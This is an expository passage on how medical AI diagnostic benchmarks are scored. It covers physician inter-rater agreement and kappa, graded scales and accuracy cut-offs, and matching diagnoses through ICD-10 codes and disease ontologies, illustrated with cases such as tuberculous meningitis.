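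Researchers can also average the raters' scores. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two raters gave different scores to 125 of 360 answers. A third rater decided the 18 with the largest differences, and the other answers received the mean of the two scores. Averaging preserves some of the disagreement, but it can produce a score that neither rater gave. If the raters instead discuss their differences, they reach a single verdict with reasons, although the more senior or more persistent physician may prevail.

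Whichever method a study uses, only the grades given before discussion show how well the judges agree. In *Benchmark evaluation of multi-modal large language models for ophthalmic diagnosis*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two ophthalmologists practise on five cases together before scoring the models' answers on a five-point scale. The ophthalmologists then re-examined the 4.7% of answers on which their scores differed by two points or more. Afterwards no scores were more than one point apart, but that follows from the procedure and doesn't show whether two other ophthalmologists would give similar scores.

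### How often two physicians agree

The longest series of comparable figures comes from the New England Journal of Medicine conference cases. Kanjee, Byron Crowe and Rodman tested GPT-4 on 70 of them in 2023. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (2025), Buckley, Crowe and colleagues gave the same 70 cases and 22 newer ones to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Crowe and Rodman graded Llama's lists of diagnoses independently and then reconciled their scores. Brodeur and colleagues used a similar procedure for o1-preview, an early version of o1. *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* reports agreement between two scorers on 100 complex cases.

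| Answers graded | Source | Same grade from both judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, conference cases | Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman | 46 of 70 (66%) | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, conference cases | Buckley, Crowe and colleagues | 72 of 92 (78%) | 0.69 |
| o1-preview, conference cases | Brodeur and colleagues | 120 of 143 (84%) | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, complex cases | *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* | 72 of 100 (72%) | 0.57 |
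| Two models and two physicians, emergency patients | Brodeur and colleagues | 496 of 911 (54%) | 0.51 |

Buckley, Crowe and colleagues used a linear-weighted kappa, which suits graded scores because it treats a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 and a 5:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between the two physicians' grades for the same answer. $D_e$ is the average distance expected if each physician kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0.39 means the grades were 61% as far apart as random ones would be, and a kappa of 0.69 means 31%. On the Landis and Koch scale, which medical studies often use to interpret kappa, agreement was "fair" for GPT-4 (0.21 to 0.40) and "substantial" for Llama (0.61 to 0.80).

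The emergency lists have the lowest raw agreement in the table but a higher kappa than the GPT-4 lists. This kappa is almost certainly weighted too, because an unweighted value of 0.51 would imply chance agreement of only about 7%, an implausibly low figure for five grades. The emergency lists came from four authors at three stages of care, so their quality probably varied more. When grades vary more, two grades picked at random differ more on average, so the same disagreement between judges lowers kappa less.

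Many of the differences between physicians' grades were small. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), the grades were within one point of each other for 92% of the conference lists and 88% of the emergency lists. But a one-point difference can change the verdict. If an answer needs a 4 to count as correct, it passes with a physician who gives it a 4 and fails with one who gives it a 3.

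In *MedEvoEval* (2026), two physicians independently graded the same 80 model diagnoses on five levels, from exact to dangerous, and chose the same level for 57. When the two best levels counted as correct and the other three as incorrect, the physicians agreed on 73, so only 7 of their 23 disagreements affected whether a diagnosis counted as correct.

Agreement also varies a lot between tasks. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated the diagnostic accuracy of triage tools from 1 to 6. They gave the same score only 25.0% of the time, though they were within a point of each other 77.5% of the time. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, two raters who only had to choose between correct and incorrect agreed on 574 of 600 answers (kappa 0.90).

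### What the disagreement means for 70% against 64%

On the 70 cases that both models received, Llama's list included the final diagnosis in 49 (70%) and GPT-4's in 45 (64%), a difference of four cases. Before discussion, the reviewers disagreed on the grades for 24 of GPT-4's 70 lists and 20 of Llama's 92.

Most of those disagreements probably did not affect the percentages, which are the same whether a wrong list gets a 2 or a 3. If about 30% of the differences in grade also changed the verdict, as in *MedEvoEval*, about seven verdicts for GPT-4 and about five for Llama would be in doubt on the shared cases. If each of these were equally likely to go either way, the gap between the models would typically shift by one or two cases. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different scales and cut-offs. It suggests that random disagreement makes the size of the four-case gap uncertain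 but would seldom produce all of it.

A difference in strictness would do more harm because its effects don't cancel out. GPT-4's grades came from the earlier study and Llama's from the later one, so the reviewers may have applied slightly different standards. In one case, the reference diagnosis was neurosyphilis (syphilis of the nervous system). GPT-4 listed "syphilis" tenth and received a 5, the grade for naming the actual diagnosis. A stricter reviewer could have given it a 4, the grade for something very close but not exact. GPT-4 would then have solved 44 cases instead of 45, and the two models' totals differed by only four.

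The choice of cases adds more uncertainty. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model solved and the other didn't. They found a P value of 0.35, so two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in three. The test also treats every verdict as certain, so it doesn't account for the judges' disagreement. The results support the paper's conclusion that Llama performed on par with GPT-4, but they don't show that Llama was better.

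A larger gap is harder to attribute to differences between the judges. On the same 70 cases, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6% and GPT-4 in 72.9%, a difference of 11 cases (P = 0.015). The grades again came from different studies, but the later reviewers would have had to be much more lenient to produce a gap this large.

### Why physicians disagree

One reason is that physicians know some fields better than others. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, declined to choose in 22, most of them unrelated to the digestive system. A physician may be equally hesitant to judge whether two rare skin diseases are the same, though the study didn't involve matching diagnoses. Specialists aren't necessarily stricter than generalists. The oral pathologists in the study by Nguyen and colleagues accepted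 one kind of cyst for another because they knew the two look identical in stained tissue. A general physician who saw only the two names might well have rejected the answer.

Physicians may also apply different match rules without realising it. Most of the 26 disagreements in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* concerned synonyms or closely related terms. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes a similar problem between a physician and a language-model judge, who agreed on 96.5% of 200 cases. They disagreed, for example, on whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" and "pneumonia" matched. The two may count as a match in an emergency department, where a provisional diagnosis can be enough to start treatment and admit the patient. Under a rule that requires the same disease, they don't match, because the first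 leaves open whether the patient has an infection or a growing tumour.

Clearer rules could probably remove some of this disagreement. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Of the disagreements sent to adjudication, 39.2% involved equivalent answers, 36.4% involved differences with no clinical importance, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. These proportions may not apply to matching diagnoses, because the experts were answering questions about patient records.

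Missing qualifiers are harder to settle with a general rule because their importance depends on the disease. Llama answered "Langerhans cell histiocytosis", a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in the organs, when the reference was "Langerhans cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver". The reviewers gave it a 5, the same score they gave "syphilis". Scans can show which organs the histiocytosis involves, but the site missing from the syphilis answer changes the treatment. Neurosyphilis usually requires intravenous penicillin for about two weeks, while a single injection is often enough for early syphilis elsewhere. A physician who generally ignores missing sites would accept both answers, but one who thinks about management might accept only the histiocytosis answer.

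Knowing the confirmed diagnosis can also influence a judge. Kanjee and Rodman had read each emergency patient's whole record, including what happened after admission, before they graded lists written at triage. To someone who knows that a scan later showed appendicitis, "abdominal infection" may look like a good answer, although at the time it would have fitted many other diseases. Hindsight could also make judges too strict, if they expect details that nobody could have known at triage. Blinding partly protects the comparison between models and physicians, because the graders have the same hindsight for every list, but it doesn't protect the absolute percentages.

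A team can reduce this problem by having one pair of physicians establish the references and another pair grade the answers. The graders would still need to know the reference, but they wouldn't have followed the patient's case to its end. The drawback is that they would also know less about which details matter in that patient.

### The dispute over human panels

Rodman, Laura Zwaan, Andrew Olson and Arjun Manrai stated one side of the dispute in the title of a 2025 NEJM AI article, *When it comes to benchmarks, humans are the only way*. In 2026 Manrai published *Medical AI has a measurement problem* in Nature. The two titles are less opposed than they sound. *Scaling Clinical Judgment*, which has Rodman and Manrai as its senior authors, gives arguments for both positions.

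Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues grant that physicians' grading has face validity, meaning it looks like a sensible measure of what it is supposed to measure. Physicians make and use diagnoses in their work. They can also notice a dangerous difference that whoever wrote the match rule didn't foresee, such as a missing site that changes the treatment. To identify an automatic judge's false accepts, someone also has to decide the right verdicts. A second automatic judge could do this, but someone would then have to check that judge too.

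A small panel of two physicians may not represent the profession. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues ask whether graders should be average physicians or experts, generalists or subspecialists, and how results would change with graders from other regions or community hospitals. In the emergency study, both graders worked at the hospital that had treated the patients. Rodman also graded Llama's and o1-preview's answers. Even GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 physician scores from seven studies, has only 11 graders.

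A high kappa doesn't answer this objection, because it measures only the agreement between the raters, not whether other physicians share their standards. Two colleagues who both accept "syphilis" for neurosyphilis will have a high kappa even if most infectious-disease specialists would reject the answer.

When two models score about the same, a different judge could reverse their ranking. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the two ophthalmologists' scores for ChatGPT-4o differed by 0.36 points on average, while their scores for HAIBU-ReMUD, a medical model, differed by 0.10 in the same direction. The gap between the models therefore changed by about a quarter of a point depending on the ophthalmologist, which is more than the difference between the models' mean scores for retinal diseases (4.12 and 4.01).

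Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues go further and warn of a possible "reproducibility crisis". Their evidence is less direct. They gave the published scoring instructions to several language models, which often disagreed with the physicians and with one another. This suggests that the physicians were applying standards missing from the instructions. But other physicians have had similar training and might apply much the same standards. A better test would be to have physicians at several other hospitals grade the same answers without knowing the original grades.

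Given current evidence, it is reasonable to keep physicians as the standard but to treat any two of them as a small sample. Studies would be more informative if they used graders from several hospitals and published the scores each grader gave before discussing the cases. Readers could then see whether a result holds for both the strictest and the most lenient grader.

### Cost, and the limits of grading during training

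Larger panels take more physician time. The emergency study already required more than 1,800 individual grades for 76 patients, and doubling the panel would double that number. The physicians also spent time reading records and discussing disagreements. To save time, researchers often have an automatic judge grade all the answers and a physician check a sample, as in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, where one physician checked 200 cases.

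Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than an evaluation does. Suppose a team trains a model on the 14,489 cases that Wu and colleagues collected from published reports, and the model writes eight answers for each case. One pass through the cases produces 115,912 answers. If two physicians each spend one minute on every answer, they need almost 3,900 hours in total, about two years of full-time work for one person, and training may involve several passes.

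Hiring more physicians wouldn't remove the delay. The model changes during training, so nobody can grade its later answers in advance. Suppose each update uses 512 answers. At one minute per answer, a physician needs eight and a half hours to grade them, and the next update has to wait. A thousand updates would take a thousand working days. A hundred pairs of physicians could grade each batch in about five minutes, but they would have to be available throughout training, and each pair would apply a slightly different rule for what counts as a match.

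For this reason, a program or a language model has to grade nearly all the answers during training. Physicians can test that judge by grading a sample of answers beforehand and further samples as training proceeds. The later samples matter because the answers change during training, and a judge that agreed with physicians on early answers may disagree with them on later ones.

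## Graded scales and the cut-off for calling an answer correct

A judge can grade answers on a scale instead of marking each one as match or no match. An answer that names the right disease without its cause can then score higher than one that names a disease of the wrong organ. To report accuracy, researchers choose a cut-off grade for counting an answer as correct. Published scales differ in what their grades measure, and moving the cut-off can change which model appears more accurate.

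### The Bond score

Kanjee and Rodman scored the emergency patients' lists on a scale that comes from a test of much older software. In *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (2012), Bond, Schwartz and colleagues compared four programs that turned a patient's findings into a list of possible diseases. They ran each program on 20 teaching cases and scored every list on a five-point scale, with 5 for a list that contained the exact diagnosis.

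Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman adapted the scale for their 2023 test of GPT-4. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues give the levels of this version:

- 5: the list contains the actual diagnosis.
- 4: it contains something very close, but not the exact diagnosis.
- 3: it contains something closely related that might have helped.
- 2: it contains something related that probably wouldn't have helped.
- 0: it contains nothing close to the diagnosis.

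Buckley, Crowe and colleagues add that the original scale ran in the opposite direction. This seems to be a mistake, because the abstract of the 2012 article gives the exact diagnosis a 5. Both versions probably also had 0 as their lowest grade. The abstract describes scores from one to five, but the weakest program had a mean of 1.70 with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.69. Twenty scores between 1 and 5 can't vary enough to produce an interval that wide.

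The top two grades measure how close the list comes to the disease, while grades 3 and 2 depend on whether the list would have helped a clinician. A wrong suggestion can help. In the neurosyphilis case, GPT-4's list also included Lyme disease, and a doctor who suspects Lyme disease may order a syphilis test at the same time.

The lower grades are harder to apply. Llama's list for the neurosyphilis case contained Cogan syndrome, sarcoidosis and other inflammatory diseases but no syphilis, and the reviewers gave it a 2. GPT-4's list for the case of Langerhans cell histiocytosis contained sarcoidosis, lymphoma and several disorders of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, and received a 0. Both lists contained diseases a doctor might reasonably consider, and the definitions alone don't explain why the first scored higher.

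### Grades that depend on treatment

Nori and colleagues use a five-level rubric based on how close the answer is to the confirmed diagnosis and the consequences of acting on the answer. Their judge compares the two diagnoses on core disease, cause, site, specificity and completeness, then picks a grade.

| Grade | Closeness to the reference | Consequence for care |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same disease or a more specific form of it, with nothing incorrect or unrelated added | None given |
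| 4 | Core disease right, but a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong | Management largely unchanged |
| 3 | Right general category with a major error in cause, site or an essential detail, or a right diagnosis with an unrelated one added | Work-up or prognosis would change |
| 2 | Superficial overlap, such as a manifestation without its cause or another disease of the same category | Work-up goes in the wrong direction |
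| 1 | No meaningful overlap, such as the wrong organ | Care would probably do harm |

The two descriptions of a grade usually agree, but not always. If a model confuses two viral infections that need the same care, its answer fits grade 2, because they are different diseases in the same category, but also grade 4, because management doesn't change. An answer that leaves treatment the same but gives the wrong prognosis partly fits grade 3 and partly fits grade 4, and the cut-off lies between those two grades.

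Still, tying the cut-off at 4 to management gives it a clear clinical meaning, whereas a cut-off at "very close", as on the Bond score, leaves each judge to decide what counts as very close.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation of large language models*, compared five models with 15 junior emergency physicians on 154 patients from a hospital in Hangzhou, China. An answer earned 2 points if it included all the major diagnoses, even if minor ones were missing, and 0 if every major diagnosis was wrong. It earned 1 point if it was nearly correct and the difference would not have affected treatment. Nori and colleagues would count such an answer as fully correct.

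An answer also earned 1 point if it suggested several major diagnoses and only one was right. The score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a nearly perfect diagnosis from an answer by a doctor who hasn't decided between several diseases.

### Separate criteria for each case

General definitions leave the judge to work out which details matter for a particular disease. *DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test in which models request brain and spine images before making a diagnosis, instead has separate scoring criteria for each case. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, uses these criteria to give the final diagnosis 0 to 3 points, which are divided by 3 to get a score between 0 and 1. The score measures how close the diagnosis is to the confirmed disease, but physicians can decide in advance what counts as close for that patient.

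Preparing case-specific scoring criteria takes a lot of work. A language model drafted a template for each case, including the criteria, and physicians had to correct errors in 137 of the 211 drafts. Case-specific criteria also make grades harder to compare, since 2 points may reflect a small omission in one case and a more serious one in another.

*DDx-TRACE* scores the location of the disease separately from the diagnosis. GPT-5.4 had the best location score of the 13 models, 0.621, but scored only 0.430 for the diagnosis, so it often found the abnormality without identifying it correctly. A scale that combines site and disease could give the same grade to an answer with only the site right and an answer with only the disease right.

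### Five answers for tuberculous meningitis

Tuberculous meningitis is an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord with *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. Doctors treat it for many months with several tuberculosis drugs, usually adding steroids at first. The table applies two scales to five possible answers, the rubric of Nori and colleagues and the *TrustMed-RL* scale, which measures only closeness to the confirmed diagnosis. The *TrustMed-RL* scale gives 1.00 for the same fully specified disease in any equivalent wording (full), 0.85 if a detail is missing or wrong (core), 0.50 for a component such as the organism (partial), and 0 for no valid match.

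Neither study graded this example, and another judge could defend different grades for some of the answers.

| Candidate | Difference from the reference | Nori and colleagues | *TrustMed-RL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | Cause missing | 3 | 0.85 |
| Bacterial meningitis | Cause too broad | 3 | 0.85 |
| Tuberculosis of the central nervous system | Exact site missing | 4 | 0.85 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* infection | Organism only | 3 | 0.50 |
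| Cryptococcal meningitis | Different organism | 2 | 0 |

With a cut-off at 4, only "tuberculosis of the central nervous system" counts as correct on the first scale. The term also covers tuberculous masses in the brain, but the main drugs are the same. On the second scale, three answers reach the core level and none reaches the full level. A model that gave these five answers would score 20% on the first scale, and either 60% or 0% on the second, depending on whether the cut-off is the core or the full level.

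The scales also rank wrong answers differently. "Meningitis" scores well above "*Mycobacterium tuberculosis* infection" on the second scale because it names the illness and lacks only the cause. But a doctor who knew only that the patient had meningitis might start with antibiotics for more common bacteria. A doctor who knew only about the tuberculosis infection would give the right drugs, though perhaps without steroids and for too short a time. On a scale that measured only the effect on treatment, the organism alone would probably score higher.

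"Bacterial meningitis" is literally true, because *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* is a bacterium. But doctors usually use the term for a sudden infection with other bacteria, such as pneumococcus, which needs different drugs. A judge who follows that usage might give the answer a 2 on the first scale and a 0 on the second.

Cryptococcal meningitis comes from a fungus and needs antifungal drugs, and steroids can make it worse. Yet *TrustMed-RL* treats the cause as a detail, and the core level allows wrong details, so on a literal reading the answer scores 0.85 as meningitis with the wrong cause. The judge's instructions are meant to prevent this by forbidding a match between different diseases that merely share anatomy. But a judge who considers tuberculous meningitis a separate disease has less reason to give plain "meningitis" 0.85. The 0.85 in the first row and the 0 in the last therefore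 depend on different definitions of the core disease.

### What averaging assumes

The grades on these scales are ordered, but the steps between them needn't be equal. On the rubric of Nori and colleagues, moving from 3 to 4 means a doctor could manage the patient largely correctly, while moving from 4 to 5 may only add a secondary detail. Averaging the grades gives both steps equal weight. It also makes one perfect answer and one useless answer worth as much as two mediocre ones.

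Suppose two models each produce lists for ten cases, and physicians grade them with the Bond score. Model A gets a 5 in five cases for naming the exact disease and a 0 in the other five for suggesting nothing close. Model B never names the disease or anything very close to it, and gets a 3 in eight cases and a 2 in two. A averages 2.5 and B averages 2.8, so B appears better. If the lowest grade were 1 instead of 0, the same answers would give A an average of 3.0 and put it ahead of B, which would stay at 2.8.

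With a cut-off at 4, A is correct in 50% of cases and B in none, whatever number the lowest grade has, because a cut-off uses only the order of the grades. But it ignores differences between grades on the same side, so a closely related disease counts the same as an unrelated one.

Averages and cut-offs are closely connected. Let $A_k$ be the share of answers with a grade of at least $k$, on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to $m$. The average grade is then

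$$\bar{s} = A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_m$$

For example, an answer graded 2 passes the cut-offs at 1 and 2, so it counts toward two of these shares. Dividing the average grade by $m$ gives the mean accuracy over all possible cut-offs, including lenient ones that few doctors would accept.

In the results from Hangzhou, Wei and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.0% for DeepSeek-V3, but only 83.1% of its answers received 2 points. The 90.0% appears to be the average score divided by two. If so, we can work out how many answers received at least 1 point.

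| | 2 points required | At least 1 point required | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | about 97% | 90.0% |
| Junior physicians | 61.5% | about 94% | 77.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 21.6 | about 3 | 12.5 |

The model leads in every column, but its lead is large only when partly correct answers are counted as wrong. The physicians gave many more 1-point answers than the model. Some of these may have been cautious lists of possibilities, and others may have been close enough to treat the patient correctly. The scale gives both kinds 1 point, so we can't tell how much the difference matters.

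An average score can also leave the share of acceptable answers very uncertain. In *DDx-TRACE*, the best average diagnosis score was 0.546, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark counts a score of 2/3 as sufficiently correct, but it uses this cut-off to find when a model first reaches the diagnosis and reports its main results as averages. With an average of 0.546, the share of answers reaching the cut-off could be 32%, if those all got full marks and the rest scored 1/3, or 82%, if those all scored exactly 2/3 and the rest scored 0.

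The two methods often agree in practice. Bond and colleagues found that the number of exact diagnoses followed the same pattern as the average scores, which were 3.45 for two programs and 2.65 and 1.70 for the other two. Agreement is less certain when models have closer scores or make different kinds of mistakes.

### Ordinary and strict accuracy

Moving a cut-off by one grade can change a result noticeably. GPT-4 scored 64% on the 70 conference cases, and 73% when Brodeur and colleagues also counted very close diagnoses. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing one model's score at a cut-off of 5 with another's at a cut-off of 4 would be misleading.

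Moving the cut-off usually affects some models more than others. *TrustMed-RL* tested models on 2,500 cases built from published reports of rare diseases and gives two accuracies for each model. The ordinary criterion counts an answer as correct if every diagnosis in the reference has a full or core match, while the strict criterion requires a full match for every one. Under either criterion, an answer can include extra diagnoses and still be correct.

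The table shows four of the models. The *TrustMed-RL* team trained the 8B model, and HealthGPT-Pro-27B is a medical model from another team. The labels 8B and 27B mean 8 billion and 27 billion parameters.

| Model | Ordinary | Strict | Correct only under the ordinary criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 22.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Trained 8B model | 37.1% | 15.3% | 21.8% |
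| HealthGPT-Pro-27B | 34.5% | 18.1% | 16.4% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 16.3 percentage points (about 400 cases) under the ordinary criterion, but by only 1.2 points (30 cases) under the strict one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 named the underlying disease much more often, but matched the reference in every detail only about as often as GPT-4o.

On the *TrustMed-RL* scale, answers that are more specific than the reference also count only as core matches, so GPT-5's core matches don't necessarily mean that it gets details wrong. If the reference is "lung cancer" and the model correctly answers "small-cell lung cancer", the answer fails the strict criterion, whereas Nori and colleagues would give it a 5. The published percentages don't show how many of GPT-5's core matches were of this kind.

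The ranking of the two smaller models depends on the criterion. The trained 8B model leads HealthGPT-Pro-27B by 2.6 points under the ordinary criterion and trails it by 2.8 under the strict one. Each figure varied by only about one point between repeated evaluations, so the reversal probably reflects a real difference in the kind of answers the models give. *TrustMed-RL* also describes the 8B model as approaching GPT-4o's performance. It comes within a point of GPT-4o under the ordinary criterion but is 5.5 points behind under the strict one.

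Averaging the four levels doesn't establish which model is better, because the result depends on how much credit a core match gets. At 0.85, a core match counts almost as much as a full one, so the average resembles ordinary accuracy. Averaged over the diagnoses in the references, the 8B model gets 34.6% of the possible credit and HealthGPT-Pro-27B gets 32.6%. If we ignore the small contribution from partial matches and treat each case as having one diagnosis, the two models would tie at a core value of about 0.52. Below that, HealthGPT-Pro-27B would lead, so a team that gave less than half credit to an answer with a missing or wrong detail would rank the models the other way round.

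The better cut-off depends on what the diagnosis is for. Ordinary accuracy is more relevant for a referral, while strict accuracy is closer to what a doctor needs when treatment depends on the subtype. However, strict accuracy also rejects some answers for being more detailed than the reference. Studies that publish the share of answers at every level of the scale let readers apply the cut-off that fits their purpose.

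## Matching through disease codes and ontologies

To grade an answer, a judge must know which names refer to the same disease and how related diseases differ. A disease catalogue can supply some of this knowledge. A program looks up both diagnoses in the catalogue and compares their entries. The same two diagnoses always get the same verdict, and anyone can check how the program reached it.

### From free text to a concept

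The program first maps each diagnosis to a concept, an entry that stands for one disease under all its names. "Kidney stone" and "nephrolithiasis", for example, should lead to the same entry. If $m(d)$ is the concept for diagnosis $d$, the program then compares $m(r)$ with $m(c)$, usually in one of three ways:

- Identity: the diagnoses match if the two concepts are the same.
- Shared category: they match if both concepts belong to the same category, such as "acute appendicitis".
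- Distance: they match, or earn partial credit, if only a few broader-narrower links separate the two concepts.

Whether a model's diagnosis counts as a match depends on the catalogue used. ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, gives every disease a code for statistics and billing. MONDO merges several disease catalogues and records which of their entries describe the same disease. ORDO, the ontology of the rare-disease database Orphanet, arranges rare diseases into groups, disorders and subtypes. MedGen, from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, collects names and identifiers for conditions with a genetic component.

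The mapping can fail before the program compares anything. An abbreviation like "MS" maps to two entries, and a phrase like "post-liver-transplant psychosis" may map to none. If the program treats a failed lookup as "no match", it will reject some correct answers because the model worded them unusually.

Distance is also a crude measure. In a hierarchy that lists the genetic forms of Loeys-Dietz syndrome under the syndrome, two of these forms are two links apart, one up and one down, but so are two different disorders in the same group. A program can use ORDO's labels to check whether two entries are subtypes of one disorder or separate disorders.

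### The three-character rule

An ICD-10 code starts with a letter and two digits, which identify the category, and further digits can add detail. K35, for example, covers acute appendicitis with or without a rupture. *GuideSkill*, which adds programs built from clinical guidelines to a language model, counts a diagnosis as correct if it has the same three-character category as the reference diagnosis. Its team first converted each reference diagnosis to a category and excluded cases that didn't clearly fit just one.

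The paper describes the comparison in two ways. According to the main text, each model returns a code and a program checks whether it equals the reference code. According to an appendix, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges whether the two diagnoses belong to the same category. The second version's verdict is harder to reproduce because it depends on the judge model's recall of the classification.

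Even an exact comparison of codes can misjudge infections, because ICD-10 classifies some by organ and others by organism. Infective endocarditis is coded I33, in the chapter on the circulatory system, whichever common bacterium causes it. An optional second code, B95.6, identifies *S. aureus*. If the confirmed diagnosis is *S. aureus* endocarditis, a rule that compares only the main category accepts both "bacterial endocarditis" and "streptococcal endocarditis", even though the latter names the wrong organism.

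The opposite problem occurs when ICD-10 separates related diseases, as it does with bacterial meningitis. Pneumococcal meningitis is in G00, in the chapter on the nervous system, together with bacterial meningitis of unstated cause. Meningococcal meningitis is in A39, in the chapter on infectious diseases, because ICD-10 keeps all meningococcal infections together. The answer "bacterial meningitis" therefore matches pneumococcal meningitis but not meningococcal meningitis, although it leaves out the bacterium in both cases.

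Other categories combine diseases that doctors distinguish. ICD-10 classifies lung cancers by site, so small-cell cancer and adenocarcinoma share C34 even though their treatments differ. Q87 includes both Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and Prader-Willi syndrome, which causes constant hunger and short stature.

| Reference | Candidate | Categories | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S. aureus* endocarditis | Bacterial endocarditis | I33 and I33 | Match |
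| *S. aureus* endocarditis | Streptococcal endocarditis | I33 and I33 | Match |
| *S. aureus* endocarditis | Endocarditis | I33 and I38 | No match |
| Pneumococcal meningitis | Bacterial meningitis | G00 and G00 | Match |
| Meningococcal meningitis | Bacterial meningitis | A39 and G00 | No match |
| Tuberculous meningitis | Tuberculosis of the central nervous system | A17 and A17 | Match |
| Type A aortic dissection | Type B aortic dissection | I71 and I71 | Match |
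| Takayasu arteritis | Vasculitis | M31 and I77 | No match |
| Takayasu arteritis | Granulomatosis with polyangiitis | M31 and M31 | Match |

The rule's worst errors are in the last two rows, where it makes both a false reject and a false accept for the same reference, Takayasu arteritis. It rejects "vasculitis", which is a true but vague description of the disease, and accepts granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a different disease that mainly affects small vessels, often in the lungs and kidneys.

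### When a category replaces the reference

Converting the reference to a category can also remove the diagnosis itself. One *GuideSkill* case describes a 30-year-old man with a painful swelling on his palate, whose biopsy suggested a soft-tissue tumour. The reference diagnosis is "Other disorders of nerve roots and plexuses" (code G54). This category includes phantom limb pain, so a model that gave that diagnosis would be marked correct. If the swelling was a benign nerve tumour, a model's correct answer would probably get a code from the chapter on tumours and be marked wrong.

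In another case, a 26-year-old woman has blood in her urine and pain when urinating. Her reference diagnosis is "Tubulo-interstitial nephritis, not specified as acute or chronic", coded N12. ICD-10 also uses N12 for pyelonephritis, a bacterial infection of the kidney, if nobody has specified whether it is acute, but uses N10 if it is acute. Matching by code would therefore accept "pyelonephritis" as an answer and reject "acute pyelonephritis".

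*GuideSkill*'s error analysis gives a rough idea of how often clinically related diagnoses fail to match by category. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system made 749 errors in 1,403 test cases. In 456 of them, the reference category was missing from the model's five suggestions. *GuideSkill* attributes 74.8% of these omissions to coding granularity, meaning that the model suggested a clinically related diagnosis from another category. That is about 341 cases, nearly a quarter of the test.

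If a clinician would have accepted the diagnoses in all 341 cases, overall accuracy would rise from 47% to 71%. The true effect is almost certainly smaller, because a related diagnosis can still be wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified its own errors. But even a fraction of those cases could matter when the systems being compared differ by only a few points.

The rule is more convincing when the diseases fit the categories well. One of the four test sets contains 94 hospital patients with abdominal pain, whose diagnoses fall into five categories. A three-character code is specific enough to identify appendicitis, but often not to identify a rare disease, because ICD-10 groups thousands of rare diseases into a limited number of categories.

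### Taking the higher of two scores

An ontology built for the task avoids some of these problems. In *CaseScope*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can diagnose a disease from several microscope images. They began with 436 cases from a teaching library, which often filed the same case under several organs and names. They mapped the labels to an ontology of 407 diseases and tumour types, following the World Health Organization's tumour classification where it applied, and later added 439 entries to the ontology for cases from published atlases.

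Each entry lists the disease's synonyms, including outdated ones such as "haemangiopericytoma" for solitary fibrous tumour. It also records the family of related diseases, the behaviour class, which is non-neoplastic (not a tumour), benign, intermediate or malignant, and whether the standard stain is enough to identify the disease. The stain isn't enough for one kidney cancer, which is defined by a rearrangement of the gene TFE3. Researchers can report such marked cases separately, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had to make allowances for them during grading.

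The scoring combines this ontology with a language-model judge. An answer gets 1 for the reference disease, a synonym or an accepted alternative, 0.5 for another disease of the same family, and 0 otherwise. The judge and the ontology program each score the answer, and the higher score counts. A correct answer can therefore still get credit when the judge misses an outdated name or the ontology lacks the model's wording.

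The program gives the half point only when both diseases are in the same behaviour class, so a diagnosis of a benign tumour scores 0 if the reference is a related cancer. This precaution is sensible because confusing the two could lead to an unnecessary operation or a missed cancer. But the rule limits only the program's score, so if the judge gives such an answer 0.5, the program's 0 has no effect.

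Zhang and colleagues compared the combined score with blinded grades for 297 answers. The two agreed exactly on 80.5% of the answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. The judge alone had a kappa of 0.73, so adding the ontology improved agreement slightly. The combined scores were still lower on average than the blinded grades, 0.32 against 0.49. Because the combined score is the higher of the judge's and the ontology's scores, the judge's scores alone must have averaged 0.32 or less.

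### A floor under the judge's score

*TrustMed-RL* uses a similar method with three public ontologies. Its judge first grades the answer on the four-level scale described earlier. A program then looks up both diagnoses in fixed copies of MedGen, MONDO and ORDO and sets a floor, the lowest score the answer can receive:

- 1.00 if at least two ontologies list the two names as the same disease.
- 0.85 if only one ontology does, if one diagnosis is a subtype of the other, or if both are subtypes of one disorder in ORDO.
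- No floor for any other relation.

If one ontology lists two names as equivalent but another lists one as a subtype of the other, the subtype relation takes precedence. If the program can't find the full diagnosis, it tries again with the core disease term, and a match on that term can also set a floor of 0.85. The final score is

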